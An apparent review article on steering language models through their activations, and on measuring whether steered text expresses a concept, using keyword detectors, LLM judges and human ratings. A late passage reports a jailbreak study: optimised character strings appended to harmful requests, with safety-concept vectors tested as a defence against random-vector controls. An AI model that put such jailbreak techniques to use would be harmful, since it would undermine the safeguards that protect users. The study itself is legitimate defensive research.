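The formula for the rise in loss has no linear term in the strength α, so a very small push barely raises the loss, but doubling that push makes the rise about four times as large. In the three-token example, the loss rises by 0.0024 at a strength of 0.1 and by 0.010 at 0.2. At a strength of 1 it rises by 0.42, almost twice what the formula predicts, because the formula is accurate only near zero.

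### Why the concept can fade or dip

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT to Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, and on 12 concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. The probabilities of single tokens rose and fell as predicted, and the loss rose on both sides of zero strength. To measure how often a concept appeared, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and had Gemma 3 12B mark whether the concept was present. The resulting curves fit the predictions less well. They were usually S-shaped, but some dipped partway.

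Some of the dips come from the text itself. A real transformer rescales the residual stream at the end, and its later layers can add only a limited amount, while the steering vector grows with α. At very large strengths, the vector outweighs everything else, and the logits approach

normalised(v) W_U

where W_U is the unembedding. The prompt no longer affects the output. The loss stops rising, and the model keeps writing the tokens that the vector promotes under the logit lens. For some vectors and some ranges of strength, the most likely token is a dash or a full stop, and the concept drops out of the text. The Eiffel Tower Llama probably hadn't reached this limit when it wrote "E E E E E". The feature's own top tokens include "lump" and "stalk", so the "E" must have come from the later layers.

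Other dips came from the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the concept seemed to appear early, fade, and then return. At low strengths the model was writing words like "cold" and "sad", and the judge was told to accept any related word, even in incoherent text. A stricter prompt, with examples of sad but harmless text, removed most of the early rise. Accepting incoherent text also helps explain why these curves can stay high at strengths where Fan and colleagues, whose judge required a coherent answer, would record a failure.

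### Choosing a layer

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering works less well in early layers. The probabilities of individual tokens still rise and fall, but the tokens that dominate at high strength are less often related to the concept. From the middle layers onward, they usually are related. For example, steering toward joy promotes "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

Middle layers are the usual choice because features there are thought to represent more abstract concepts than features near the input or output. Louapre left out the features in layers 3, 7 and 27 for this reason, so the experiment doesn't test this assumption. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector, however, worked best at layer 6 of 48. This may be because they added it only at the start of the prompt, and an early layer leaves more attention blocks to carry the signal to later tokens.

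### What effective steering costs in fluency

The Eiffel Tower results concern one concept in one model. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) covers 60 concepts, from "carrot" to "skating", and four models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers tested a base version of each model, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to answer requests. For each combination of concept, method and model, they generated 1,000 continuations of generic prompts such as "Tell a story". They compared three steering methods, including CAA, with naming the concept in the prompt and with light fine-tuning on 400 sentences about it. An LLM judge gave the same three ratings as in AxBench, and the researchers report each rating separately.

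On base models, steering that introduced the concept also made the text much less fluent and made the model ignore the prompt, largely because of repetition. One model steered toward carrots repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Of the three steering methods, CAA best balanced concept and fluency, but prompting and fine-tuning did better on both. Steering was better at removing a concept than adding one, and all three methods beat prompting and fine-tuning at making continuations of hostile prompts less toxic.

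In Macocco and colleagues' experiments, steering instruction-tuned models toward a concept almost failed. The steered texts stayed on task but scored barely higher for the concept than unsteered ones. This can't be true of every setup, because the Eiffel Tower Llama was also instruction-tuned, as were at least two of Fan and colleagues' three models. Their sweeps of steering strength went high enough to break the text, so some lower strength was bound to have an effect. Macocco and colleagues' steering hardly changed the tuned models' fluency, which suggests that it was too weak for them. The researchers recommend tuning the settings for each model where the method allows it.

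They also found that perplexity, the usual check on steered text, had zero correlation with the judge's fluency ratings across models and methods, while the ratio of distinct to total words had a correlation of 0.81. A looping text about carrots had a perplexity of 4.3, because each repetition is easy to predict, whereas the fluent question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had a perplexity of 50. A researcher who picks the strength with the lowest perplexity may therefore pick one that makes the model loop.

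### Topical focus in summaries

Steering compares better with prompting in *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026), which steers summaries of news articles, chat conversations and scientific papers. The topic experiments use a news dataset with 50 topics, each with a written description. The steering vector for a topic is the average difference between the activations on its description and those on the other 49.

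They measured topical focus with word lists. The topics come from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents and gives each word a weight. One topic's top words are "children", "child", "parents", "birth" and "born". Braun and colleagues used several scores:

- One reduces words to their dictionary forms and adds up the weights of the topic words that appear in the summary, divided by the total weight of the topic's top words.
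- Another is the share of the summary's tokens that match tokens of the topic's top words.
- A third runs the LDA model on the summary and reads off how much of it the model assigns to the topic.

The scores rose with strength up to 2 and fell at 5, where the text broke down. The effect was small between −1 and 1. For Llama 3.2 1B, the average topic score was 0.14 with a neutral prompt and 0.16 with a prompt that asked for the topic. With steering, it was 0.16 at strength 1 and 0.25 at strength 2.

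Much of the gain at strength 2 may come with a loss of summary quality. Above that strength, quality fell sharply in every model. The models first invented facts that suited the steering direction, such as good news that wasn't in the article, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the direction. Scores based on topic words can't detect the invented facts and may rise with the repetition until the text collapses. In one check, which seems to have used vectors for simpler or more complex language, an LLM judge's fluency rating fell from 0.98 without steering to 0.93 at strength 1 and 0.45 at strength 2.

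Steering had the advantage mainly on small models, which follow instructions poorly. On larger models, steering and prompting were about equally strong, and prompting hardly affected quality. Moderate steering combined with a prompt asking for the topic did better than either method alone, though high strengths still ruined the text. The instruction also differs from Louapre's. A prompt can easily make a model mention the Eiffel Tower, but the article being summarized limits how far a summary can focus on a topic.

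Braun and colleagues also tried applying the vector only when needed. Before each token, they measured how far the current activation lay along the line from the average activation for text without the property to the average for text with it. If it was already past the average for text with the property, they did not add the vector for that token. This reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control over the property. Like clamping, this method limits steering when the model has already written several words about the concept.

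The effect of model size is less clear. Braun and colleagues tested 13 models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that larger models were easier to control and held up better under strong steering. Macocco and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen and found that steering became less effective as the model grew. Both groups found that steered text stayed more fluent in larger models. Their results on control may differ because they used different tasks or set the steering strength differently.

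### Predicting whether a push will work

The right strength varies by concept and prompt, and finding it usually means generating many full texts. In Fan and colleagues' data, steering toward some concepts went from having no effect to producing nonsense within a narrow range of strengths, while other concepts had a wide useful range. Difference-of-means vectors succeeded in 16% to 22% of attempts, depending on the model. Formatting concepts, such as emojis or uppercase, are easy to check in the output but had the lowest success rates, at 9% to 12%, compared with 20% to 27% for personas and topics.

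Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer a geometric reason why prompts respond differently to steering. For each prompt, they recorded the activation with and without an added request for the concept. The difference is the ideal push for that prompt. An ordinary steering vector, averaged over many texts, points partly along this ideal direction and partly sideways. They shrank the sideways part to zero in 25 steps and tested a range of steering strengths at each step. With the sideways part intact, the concept appeared at a lower strength, but so did broken text. Removing it gave the most stable text, but the concept appeared only at a higher strength.

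They argue that nobody can tell from the steering vector and the ideal push alone whether the sideways part will help or hurt on a given prompt. A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same vector. In two dimensions, for example, (1, 1) could be one concept or the sum of two concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two prompts with the same ideal push can therefore react differently to the same vector. In the experiments, prompts with similar ideal pushes did not need similar strengths for the concept to appear (correlation −0.03).

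The argument leaves open whether other information could predict the outcome. Fan and colleagues built a predictor that uses the model's reaction to the push:

1. Generate the first six tokens with the steering vector.
2. Run the unsteered model on the prompt and the same six tokens. Both runs process identical text, so any difference between their activations comes from the vector.
3. At several layers and tokens, measure how large the difference is and how closely it points along the steering vector.
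4. Feed these measurements to a classifier made of decision trees, which predicts an understeered, successful or oversteered text.

For difference-of-means vectors, the predictor's macro-F1 was about 0.8 on new prompts for concepts in its training data and 0.72 on new concepts. Macro-F1 is the average, over the three outcomes, of a score that penalises both misses and false alarms. The first two tokens provided over 75% of the useful information, and the direction of the shift mattered more than its size. The predictor identified 87% to 93% of oversteered texts. It did worst on successfully steered texts, misclassifying 20% to 37% of them as understeered.

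Even so, the predictor greatly reduces the computation needed to find a working strength. Fan and colleagues used it to rank all the strengths for a prompt and concept, then generated full texts from the top of the ranking until one succeeded, with a limit of 20 tries. This reached 98% of the success rate of trying every strength while generating only about 11% as many tokens.

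## How a keyword detector works and how well it agrees with judges

After choosing a layer and a strength, a researcher still has to check whether the concept appears in the steered text. Fan and colleagues had an LLM judge label all 1.4 million of their steered texts, while Turner and colleagues searched theirs for nine wedding-related words. A keyword detector needs no second model and always gives the same answer for the same text. Its accuracy depends on which words are on the list, what counts as a match, and how the matches are turned into a score.

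### Choosing the words

When a concept has a proper name, one keyword may be enough to detect it. To monitor the Eiffel Tower Llama, Louapre checked each answer for "eiffel". But texts about abstract concepts often don't name them. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (*From Stories to Features*, 2026) had two language models write roughly two million short stories to illustrate 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as admitting an error and hiding it. For the median pair, no story contained the name of its concept, so a search for the name would have found nothing.

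They chose words by contrast instead, using the stories as data:

1. Collect texts that express the concept and texts that express its opposite.
2. For each word, count how many texts on each side contain it.
3. Drop common words. Their list of 68 includes "the", "is" and "you".
4. Keep the 20 words with the largest difference in favour of the concept.

The counts also show how well each word would work as a detector on its own. This table covers the English stories, with 200 on each side.

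| Concept | Word | Stories with the concept | Stories with its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting an error | sorry | 39 | 0 |
| Admitting an error | admit | 76 | 18 |
| Self-preservation | protecting | 30 | 5 |
| Self-preservation | survival | 52 | 21 |

A detector's recall is the share of concept texts it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of other texts on which it fires. "Sorry" has a recall of 19.5% and a false positive rate of zero. "Admit" has a recall of 38% and a false positive rate of 9%. If the two words occurred independently, a list with both would catch 50% of the concept texts and fire on 9% of the others. Adding a word can raise either rate but never lower it, so a longer list may catch more concept texts but also fire on more of the others.

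Choosing keywords by contrast also picks up the habits of whoever wrote the texts. One of the 1,036 concepts is steganographic intent, the aim of hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. The phrase "this isn't" appears in 52 of its 200 stories and in only one story in the contrasting set. Nobody would put that phrase on a list by hand, and it would probably fail on text from another source. Researchers therefore have to measure a list's error rates on texts that weren't used to make it.

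The contrast texts matter as much as the texts about the concept. If a researcher contrasts wedding stories with funeral stories, "bride" stays on the keyword list, but "church", "guests" and "flowers" probably drop out because both kinds of story use them. If the contrast texts are random web pages, all four words could stay. The first list is suited to telling weddings from funerals, and the second to telling weddings from most other things.

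To test how well words alone can separate concept stories from opposite stories, Scherbakov and colleagues built a detector that uses the whole vocabulary. It represents each story by its words and two-word phrases, giving more weight to those that are rare across stories. It then subtracts the average opposite story from the average concept story, as one would to make a steering vector, but using words. A new story's score is how far it lies along that difference. For the median pair, a random concept story outscored a random opposite story 98.6% of the time. The result hardly changed when they removed 107 function words.

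That test is easier than real use, since the same two models wrote the stories used to build and test the detector. Even so, the figure was only 72% for egoism against altruism and 83% for truthfulness against lying. A lie and a true statement can use exactly the same words, in which case no keyword list can separate them.

A keyword list made for building a steering vector may not work well for a detector. Wang and colleagues' clue lists leave out variants and close synonyms of the target word, which are some of the most useful words for a detector.

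### Matching the list to the text

The simplest rule looks for a listed word as a string of letters anywhere in the text. This works for "eiffel", which hardly ever occurs inside another word, but it wrongly matches "wed", one of Turner and colleagues' nine words, in "allowed", "followed" and "Wednesday". A rule that accepts only whole words avoids these false matches but misses related words, such as "brides" and "bridesmaid" for "bride", or "marrying" for "marry".

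Braun and colleagues reduce every word to its dictionary form before comparing it with the topic words, so "marries", "married" and "marrying" all become "marry". This also turns "groomed" into "groom", which can produce false matches for weddings because the verb more often refers to caring for animals. Ignoring capital letters is usually safe, although it merges the month of May with the verb "may".

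Searching for tokens instead of words causes errors because a tokenizer can split the same word in several ways. A token search for "weddings" misses "Weddings" at the start of a line, which GPT-2 splits into "W", "edd" and "ings". Llama splits "Eiffel" into "E", "iff" and "el", so a search for the token "E" would count the "E E E E E" of an oversteered model as repeated mentions of Eiffel. Converting the tokens back to text before searching avoids both errors.

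Louapre noticed that the steered Llama sometimes misspelled "Eiffel", and the judge still accepted the misspelling as a reference to the tower. A detector can allow for this by accepting words that differ from a listed word by one letter. That is safe for "eiffel", but "bride" would then also match "pride", "bribe" and "bridge".

Some errors remain under any matching rule. A tip on how to groom a poodle is a false positive for the wedding list, and a reception described only through its toasts, confetti and cake is a false negative. Adding "confetti" and "cake" to the list would catch the reception but also birthday parties.

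### Presence, count and share

Presence is the simplest score. A text counts as positive if it contains at least one listed word, and the result is a percentage of texts, like Turner and colleagues' 90%. It is easy to interpret, but it depends on length. If each word of a text has a probability q of being on the list, a text of n words contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n

At q = 0.1%, that is 4.9% for a 50-word answer and 18.1% for a 200-word answer. A steering vector that only made answers four times as long would appear to make the concept almost four times as common.

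Text length has a large effect on the baseline at the lengths that papers use, so a baseline measured at one length can't be used for another. Turner and colleagues' baseline rate of about 2% is for 40-token completions. At the same rate per token, 23% of unsteered 512-token texts, the limit in Louapre's final test, would contain a wedding word.

The formula overstates the effect somewhat because listed words cluster. A text that contains "bride" once usually contains it again, so the wedding words are concentrated in fewer texts. If the words came in groups of three, the rate for 200-word answers would be about 6% instead of 18%. Cutting the steered and unsteered texts to the same number of words solves the problem without assuming anything about clustering.

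Counting the listed words shows whether a text is about the concept or only mentions it in passing. But a model that keeps repeating itself can reach any count, so Arad and colleagues excluded steering strengths at which the average count was above three. Dividing the count by the total number of words corrects for length but not for repetition, since a text that consists only of the word "bride" has a share of 100%.

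The result also depends on how a researcher averages the share of listed words. Suppose nine answers of 100 words contain no listed word, and a tenth repeats "bride" 400 times. Pooling all the words gives a share of 31%, while averaging the ten answers' shares gives 10%. Presence, the fraction of answers that contain a listed word, is also 10%. Only presence would stay the same if the tenth answer were a sensible paragraph about a wedding.

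Scherbakov and colleagues pooled their keywords and measured the share of the text they made up. They had little choice, because the keywords included ordinary words such as "survival" and "protecting", and the test prompts were already on the concept's theme. The 20 selected words made up 1.87% of the unsteered answers. At that rate, a detector that checks whether any keyword is present would fire on 61% of unsteered 50-word answers and 85% of 100-word answers, which leaves little room for steering to show an effect.

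### Correcting for the detector's errors

If a researcher knows a detector's recall and false positive rate, simple algebra gives an estimate of how many texts really contain the concept. Let p be the true share. The detector fires on some texts with the concept and on some without it:

observed = recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (observed − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

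Suppose the detector fires on 62% of steered texts, its false positive rate is 2%, and its recall is 80%. Then p, the share of texts about weddings, is (62 − 2)/(80 − 2) = 60/78, or 77%. In a batch of 1,000 texts, 769 are about weddings and the detector catches 615 of them. It also fires on about 5 of the other 231, for a total of 620. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

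The false positive rate usually comes from unsteered texts. This baseline is slightly too high because some unsteered texts really are about weddings, but the difference hardly matters when the rates are this small. If half of the 2% of unsteered texts flagged by the detector were really about weddings, the false positive rate would be about 1% and the estimate would still be 77%.

Recall matters far more, and someone has to measure it by reading texts. If a person labels 50 wedding texts and the detector catches 40 of them, the true recall could plausibly be from 69% to 91%, which gives corrected estimates from 90% down to 67%. A recall of 60% would give a corrected estimate of 103%, which is impossible, so at least one of the rates would have to be wrong.

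The formula also assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same for steered texts as for the texts the researcher measured them on. Steering can easily break this assumption because it acts on the words themselves. A vector that makes "bride" and "marriage" more likely will put a listed word into almost every text about weddings, which raises recall. It will also put listed words into texts about other things, such as a recipe described as a marriage of flavours, which raises the false positive rate. If steering moved recall from 80% to 95% and the false positive rate from 2% to 30%, the same 62% would mean that only 49% of the texts were about weddings.

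Recall can also fall, because steering can promote words that are missing from the keyword list. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recorded which tokens became most likely at a very high steering strength. Steering toward medicine promoted "clinical" and "patients", which are obvious keywords. Steering toward apathy promoted "okay", "yeah", "whatnot" and "probably". These words may well sound apathetic, but few people would list them as keywords for apathy, and a detector that used them would flag most casual conversation.

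One way around the problem is to label texts from the steered batch itself, sampling separately from those that triggered the detector and those that didn't. Suppose that 38 of 50 texts with a match turn out to be about weddings, and so do 3 of 50 texts without one. The estimate is then

0.62 × 38/50 + 0.38 × 3/50 = 49%

This works no matter how steering has changed the error rates, but it requires about 100 new labels for every combination of layer and strength. Most researchers get these labels from an LLM judge.

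### How keyword scores compare with judges' scores

In the Eiffel Tower sweep, Louapre found a correlation of 0.45 between the presence of "eiffel" and the judge's rating for including the tower. The table shows how each measure correlates with the others in the sweep. Surprise is the average improbability of the text under the unsteered model, and repetition is the share of three-word sequences that are repeats.

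| | Judge's tower rating | Instruction following | Fluency | Surprise | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "eiffel" present | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| Judge's tower rating | – | −0.28 | −0.37 | 0.57 | 0.00 |

The judge's rating correlates more strongly with surprise than with the presence of "eiffel". This makes sense because surprise measures how improbable an answer is for the unsteered model, and an answer that brings the Eiffel Tower into advice about starting a business is improbable however it refers to the tower. Louapre attributes the gap between the rating and the keyword measure to misspellings and to indirect references, such as a large metal structure built in Paris. The rating also falls as fluency rises, while the presence of "eiffel" doesn't. Perhaps the misspelled and indirect references come mostly from strongly steered answers, which are also the least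 fluent.

A correlation of 0.45 can come from missed detections, false positives, or both. For example, if the judge found the tower in 50 of 100 answers, a detector that flagged 17 of those 50 and none of the others would have a correlation of 0.45. A detector that flagged more of the 50 but also some of the others could have the same correlation.

The correlation also depends on how common the concept is. The wedding detector with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate has a correlation of 0.79 with the truth when half the texts are about weddings. Its correlation falls to 0.59 when only 2% of them are. Louapre's 0.45 comes from one sweep with a particular mix of steering strengths, and another sweep could give a different number even with the same detector.

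Scherbakov and colleagues compared the two measures in Qwen3-8B across 20 pairs of concepts, chosen so that some steered well and others badly. They expressed steering strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at the steered layer. They scored steering with the same harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency that AxBench uses, with the open model gpt-oss-120b as judge.

| Strength | Share of listed words | Steering score (0–2) |
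|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87% | not reported |
| 0.1 | 2.26% | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 2.83% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.99% | 1.35 |

At the highest strength, the share of listed words had risen for all 20 pairs and had more than doubled on average, so the word count is a good check that steering has some effect. But between strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, the share rose by two-fifths while the judge's steering score barely changed. A researcher who chose the strength by word count would keep increasing it after the judge's score had stopped improving.

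They then ranked the 20 pairs by how much the share of listed words had increased, and again by steering score. The Spearman correlation, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.36. With only 20 pairs, the plausible range runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the relationship could be fairly strong or nonexistent.

Part of this disagreement comes from fluency and relevance, which a word count isn't meant to measure. The steering score drops to zero when a text is incoherent or ignores the prompt, even if the concept appears throughout. Comparing the word count with the judge's concept rating alone, as Louapre did, is a fairer test.

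Another measure that takes little compute agreed much better with the judge. Macocco and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a small language model that turns texts into vectors, with similar vectors for texts with similar meanings. They compared the vector for the concept's name, such as "carrot", with the vector for each generated text. The similarity had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the judge's concept rating. This measure needs no word list, and it can detect a text about carrots that never uses the word.

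The 0.97 isn't comparable with Louapre's 0.45 because Macocco and colleagues averaged each measure over all the texts and concepts for each combination of model and method, then correlated the 48 averages. Averaging over thousands of texts removes nearly all the random disagreement about individual texts. A keyword detector might also look much better after such averaging, but they didn't test one. Both of their measures also gave high scores to texts that kept repeating the concept's name, so close agreement between them doesn't show that either one measures good steering.

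### How well judges agree with people

All these comparisons treat the judge as the standard. Several teams have checked their judges against human readers.

Gao and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to sort steered texts into normal answers, answers with the concept, and corrupted text. One person labelled 102 of the texts using the same instructions, and 94% of the labels matched the model's. The model was right in 96% of the cases where it detected the concept, and it found 92% of the texts that had it. These rates imply a false positive rate of about 1%, so if the model detected the concept in 50% of texts, the true share would be about 54%. But half of the 102 texts were corrupted, and corrupted text is easy to recognise. On the rest, about nine in ten labels matched.

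Macocco and colleagues rated 1,200 texts themselves, without knowing which model or method had produced them, and compared their ratings with those of their judge, OLMo 2 32B. They report a linear kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (average gap between the two ratings) / (average gap expected by chance)

For the concept, the human and the judge gave the same rating from 0 to 2 in 84% of cases and were two points apart in 5%. The average gap was 0.21 points. Kappa was 0.78, which implies that unrelated ratings with the same overall distribution would have differed by about 0.96 points on average. The human raters had an average kappa of 0.82 with one another on a shared set of 30 texts, across all their ratings and not just those for the concept.

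Exact agreement on fluency was slightly higher, at 85%, but kappa was only 0.62. Most texts received the same fluency rating, so two raters would often agree by chance. Percentage agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the ratings varied. Kappa was lowest, at 0.46, for following the instruction. The judge and the humans differed on 371 texts, and on 176 of these the judge gave full credit while the humans gave only partial credit. Most of those 176 answers merely elaborated on the instruction. For example, a model asked to "explain a belief" would define the word "belief".

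Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, recruited 23 people to rate 296 texts from four steering methods and the unsteered model. The judge model was Qwen 2.5 32B. Each rater scored a text's fluency before seeing the instruction, and its relevance before seeing the concept, so that one rating couldn't influence the next. The study excluded anyone who failed either of two test items, one of which required a fluency rating of zero for a text that repeated the same sentence three times.

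The humans and the judge ranked the five sources of text in the same order, but they often disagreed about individual texts. The Spearman correlation between their ratings was 0.55 for the concept and 0.19 for fluency. The judge was stricter about fluency, giving a middle rating to 175 of the 296 texts, while the humans gave the top rating to 77% of them.

The human raters also disagreed with one another. When two or more people rated the same text, they gave the same concept rating only 55% of the time. The concepts were much vaguer than "carrot", for example "references to temporal states and experiences related to aging". Xenos and colleagues also had to tell the raters to ignore whether the concept belonged in the answer, because otherwise they marked down the out-of-place mentions that steering is supposed to produce. A judge can't match human ratings closely when people differ this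 much about what the concept is.

| Study | Judge | Texts checked | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 102 | 94% same label, out of three |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 200 | 87% same label, success or failure |
| Macocco and colleagues | OLMo 2 32B | 1,200 | 84% same concept rating, 0 to 2 |
| Xenos and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 32B | 296 | 0.55 rank correlation for concept ratings |

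The rows differ in concepts, scales and mix of texts, so the table can't show which judge is best. It does suggest that judges are fairly reliable for concrete concepts and much less reliable for vague ones.

Random errors on single texts have little effect on comparisons between methods. If a judge's rating of one text typically differs from a human's by 0.8 points, the average over 60 texts differs by only about 0.1. In Xenos and colleagues' study, the best method scored 1.01 with both the humans and the judge, while the runner-up scored 0.50 and 0.66. That gap is several times larger than the error in the average.

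Averaging more samples makes a curve smoother but doesn't remove systematic error. In the experiments by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the judge counted "cold" and "sad" as evidence of evil because its prompt told it to accept any related word, so it worked much like a keyword detector with an unlimited list. A stricter prompt removed most of the error.

Judges also have a baseline rate, although papers report it less often than for keywords. In Xenos and colleagues' main experiment, unsteered answers from the three models averaged between 0.15 and 0.17 on the combined scale from 0 to 2. Since no answer can score above 2, the judge must have found some trace of the concept in at least 7% or 8% of the unsteered answers. Scherbakov and colleagues had the judge rate an unsteered answer to every prompt and reported the difference between the steered and unsteered ratings, which corrects for the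 baseline as a keyword baseline does.

Scherbakov and colleagues, like Louapre, told the judge to ignore grammar and coherence when rating the concept. A looping text can therefore get a high concept rating, and only the separate fluency rating shows the problem. Reporting the concept rating alone has much the same weakness as reporting a keyword count.

### When to use which measure

A keyword detector suits cases where the concept has a distinctive name, the sweep is large and the texts are of equal length. Macocco and colleagues' experiment on adding concepts has 2.9 million texts, and three ratings for each would take 8.6 million calls to a judge. A word search over the same texts would take minutes on an ordinary computer. It can also cover texts that a judge fails to rate. Because of its safety training, the judge Macocco and colleagues used often gave no rating for how well a model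 had followed a toxic prompt.

The detector is a poor choice when the concept is a tone or an attitude, or when it differs from its opposite mainly in meaning, as with lying and truthfulness. It is also poor for picking the steering strength, since the keyword count can keep rising after the text has stopped improving. In these cases a judge is better, provided that its instructions define what does and doesn't count as the concept. The evidence supports using embedding similarity to compare the average success of whole methods, but not to decide whether a particular text contains the concept.

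Louapre searched for good steering strengths using the harmonic mean of the judge's scores. Many answers scored exactly zero, which gave the search no direction, so Louapre added a small penalty based on surprise and repetition in those cases. Louapre used the "eiffel" detector only for monitoring, considering it too crude and too hard to extend to other concepts.

Any claim about the absolute share of texts that contain a concept still requires human labels, because only human readers can estimate the error rates of detectors and judges. The most informative texts to label are those on which the detector and the judge disagree. If only the detector fires, the text may use a listed word in another sense, such as "groom" for someone who cares for horses. If only the judge finds the concept, the text may describe it without a listed word, as an account of a wedding reception might, or the judge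 may be wrong, for example by mistaking sadness for evil.

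## Whether a steered model expresses the concept or only its words

Testing a steered model by counting the same keywords used to steer it is circular. Suppose a researcher adds up the word directions for "wedding", "bride", "groom" and six related words, steers a model with the sum, and finds that the share of texts containing any of the nine rises from 2% to 90%. The share might have risen just as much if steering had only made those words likelier and the model had scattered them through texts about an unrelated subject, such as taxes.

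### The circularity argument

The objection has four steps:

1. Steering with a word list makes the listed words more likely.
2. A keyword detector with the same list fires when one of those words appears.
3. The score therefore rises whether the model writes about the concept or only uses its words.
4. A result that would appear either way is no evidence that the model expresses the concept.

The first two steps hold by design for any method that computes its push from the list. The third step is easier to dispute. Each word a language model generates affects the words that follow, so once "bride" is in the text, other details of a wedding become more likely. Dathathri and colleagues' weighted decoding, which boosts the listed words without changing the activations, partly supports this. It produced on-topic text about three times as often as unchanged GPT-2, though nearly two-thirds of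 its texts were still off topic.

Steering through the activations also makes related words outside the keyword list more likely, as the Plug and Play samples showed. This suggests that steering does more than repeat the list. A detector that searches only for listed words misses this effect, which is a reason to change the detector rather than trust its score.

The fourth step is too strong. A high score is worthless as evidence only if vectors that promote just the words get one as often as vectors that carry the concept. Suppose vectors that carry the concept score above 80% 19 times in 20, and word-only vectors do so 16 times in 20. A researcher who was 50% confident that a vector carries the concept should be about 54% confident after seeing such a score. A control is more useful the more often word-only vectors fail it. If they passed a different test only 2 times in 20, and vectors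 that carry the concept still passed 19 times in 20, a pass would justify about 90% confidence.

The problem also arises when the vector doesn't come from a list. It affects Arad and colleagues' token counts, for example. Scherbakov and colleagues counted words they had selected from the same stories that produced their vectors. Turner and colleagues made their vector from the prompt "weddings", which is also one of the nine words they searched for.

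Outputs from Scherbakov and colleagues' experiments show that a concept and the words associated with it can appear separately. When they steered Qwen3-8B toward hate and asked for a short post on whether homework helps children, it called homework a harmful practice that stifles critical thinking. The answer is hostile but contains no word for hatred. In another experiment, they steered toward 20 concepts with everyday prompts, such as a question about how to spend a weekend, in seven languages. Steering was 10 to 16 times as strong as in their main experiments at the same setting. At the two higher strengths, the LLM judge gave credit for only one concept, using the first person, and those answers had collapsed into a repeated "I", which a word count would also have scored as a success.

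### What each control rules out

The simplest control is to score the output with words that weren't used for steering. A researcher could split 18 wedding words at random, steer with nine and count the other nine. If those also become more common, the score can't come only from directly boosting the steering words. It can still come from association, because related words have overlapping directions. A text that strings together "bridesmaid", "confetti" and "vows" would pass without describing a wedding. Held-out words show that steering reaches a topic's wider vocabulary, but someone still has to check that the texts make sense. If the vector is made from prompts or stories, the scoring list also has to exclude the words in those texts.

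Comparing a concept with a near-synonym or a neighbouring topic tests whether its vector is specific. If a wedding vector raises words about birthday parties as much as words about weddings, it represents celebrations in general. Wang and colleagues built such a contrast into their bank and treasury clues, but most vectors lack one. Among Scherbakov and colleagues' 1,036 vectors, the warmth vector has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with empathy and 0.85 with care, while its median similarity to the others is 0.16. Adding the warmth vector is therefore almost the same as adding the empathy vector. The researchers recomputed each vector from two separate halves of its stories and found that neighbouring concepts differed by more than twice the sampling noise. So the warmth and empathy vectors are distinct, but a reader might still be unable to tell a text steered toward one from a text steered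 toward the other.

Researchers can test whether the effect depends on the concept by steering with vectors for unrelated concepts. A vector for volcanoes should not change the wedding count. If the count rises, the vector may be doing something that many concept vectors do, such as making answers longer. Choosing an unrelated concept takes care because the vectors share large components. In the three models that Scherbakov and colleagues studied, 23% to 25% of the total squared length of all the vectors lies along one direction that runs roughly from bad to good. "Earning trust" and "collaboration" are near the good end, and "exploitation" is near the bad end. A vector for trust would be a poor control for compassion, since both probably push toward the good end.

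Turner and colleagues used random vectors of equal length to rule out the possibility that any large disturbance would have the same effect. Scherbakov and colleagues used the same control in an experiment on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They added an optimised string of characters to 520 harmful requests, then steered at the last token of the prompt with vectors for safety concepts, such as refusing to help with weapons. An automatic grader scored how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 1.

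| Vector added at strength 0.5 | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.340 | 0.101 |
| Random, same length | 0.377 | 0.332 | 0.103 |
| Safety concepts | 0.079 | 0.201 | 0.091 |

In Qwen, random vectors reduced harmful answers a third as much as the safety vectors did, so a comparison with the unsteered model alone would have overstated the concepts' effect. In Llama, random vectors had almost no effect. Gemma seldom gave harmful answers even without steering, so there was little to reduce.

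Vectors of equal length don't necessarily disturb the model equally. Feed-forward blocks in the middle of the network partly cancel a push from an added vector, some directions more than others. Scherbakov and colleagues measured this in Qwen by adding small pushes at each block. At block 10, the feed-forward network cancelled 19% of a push along a typical concept vector and 34% of a random push. A random vector therefore fades faster than a concept vector of the same length, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. Vectors for unrelated concepts are a harder baseline because the model treats them more like the vector being tested.

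The prompt can also introduce the concept before steering. Scherbakov and colleagues had a language model write prompts on the theme of each pair of concepts without favouring either side. For hardiness and helplessness, one prompt asked for a post on whether people can change their socioeconomic circumstances. This is a sensible way to test which side the steered model takes, but the vector only has to shift an answer that is already on the subject. An unrelated prompt, such as one about houseplants, would test whether the vector can introduce the concept by itself. Some vectors, such as Wang and colleagues' clue vectors, are designed not to do this.

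### Replacing the most distinctive words

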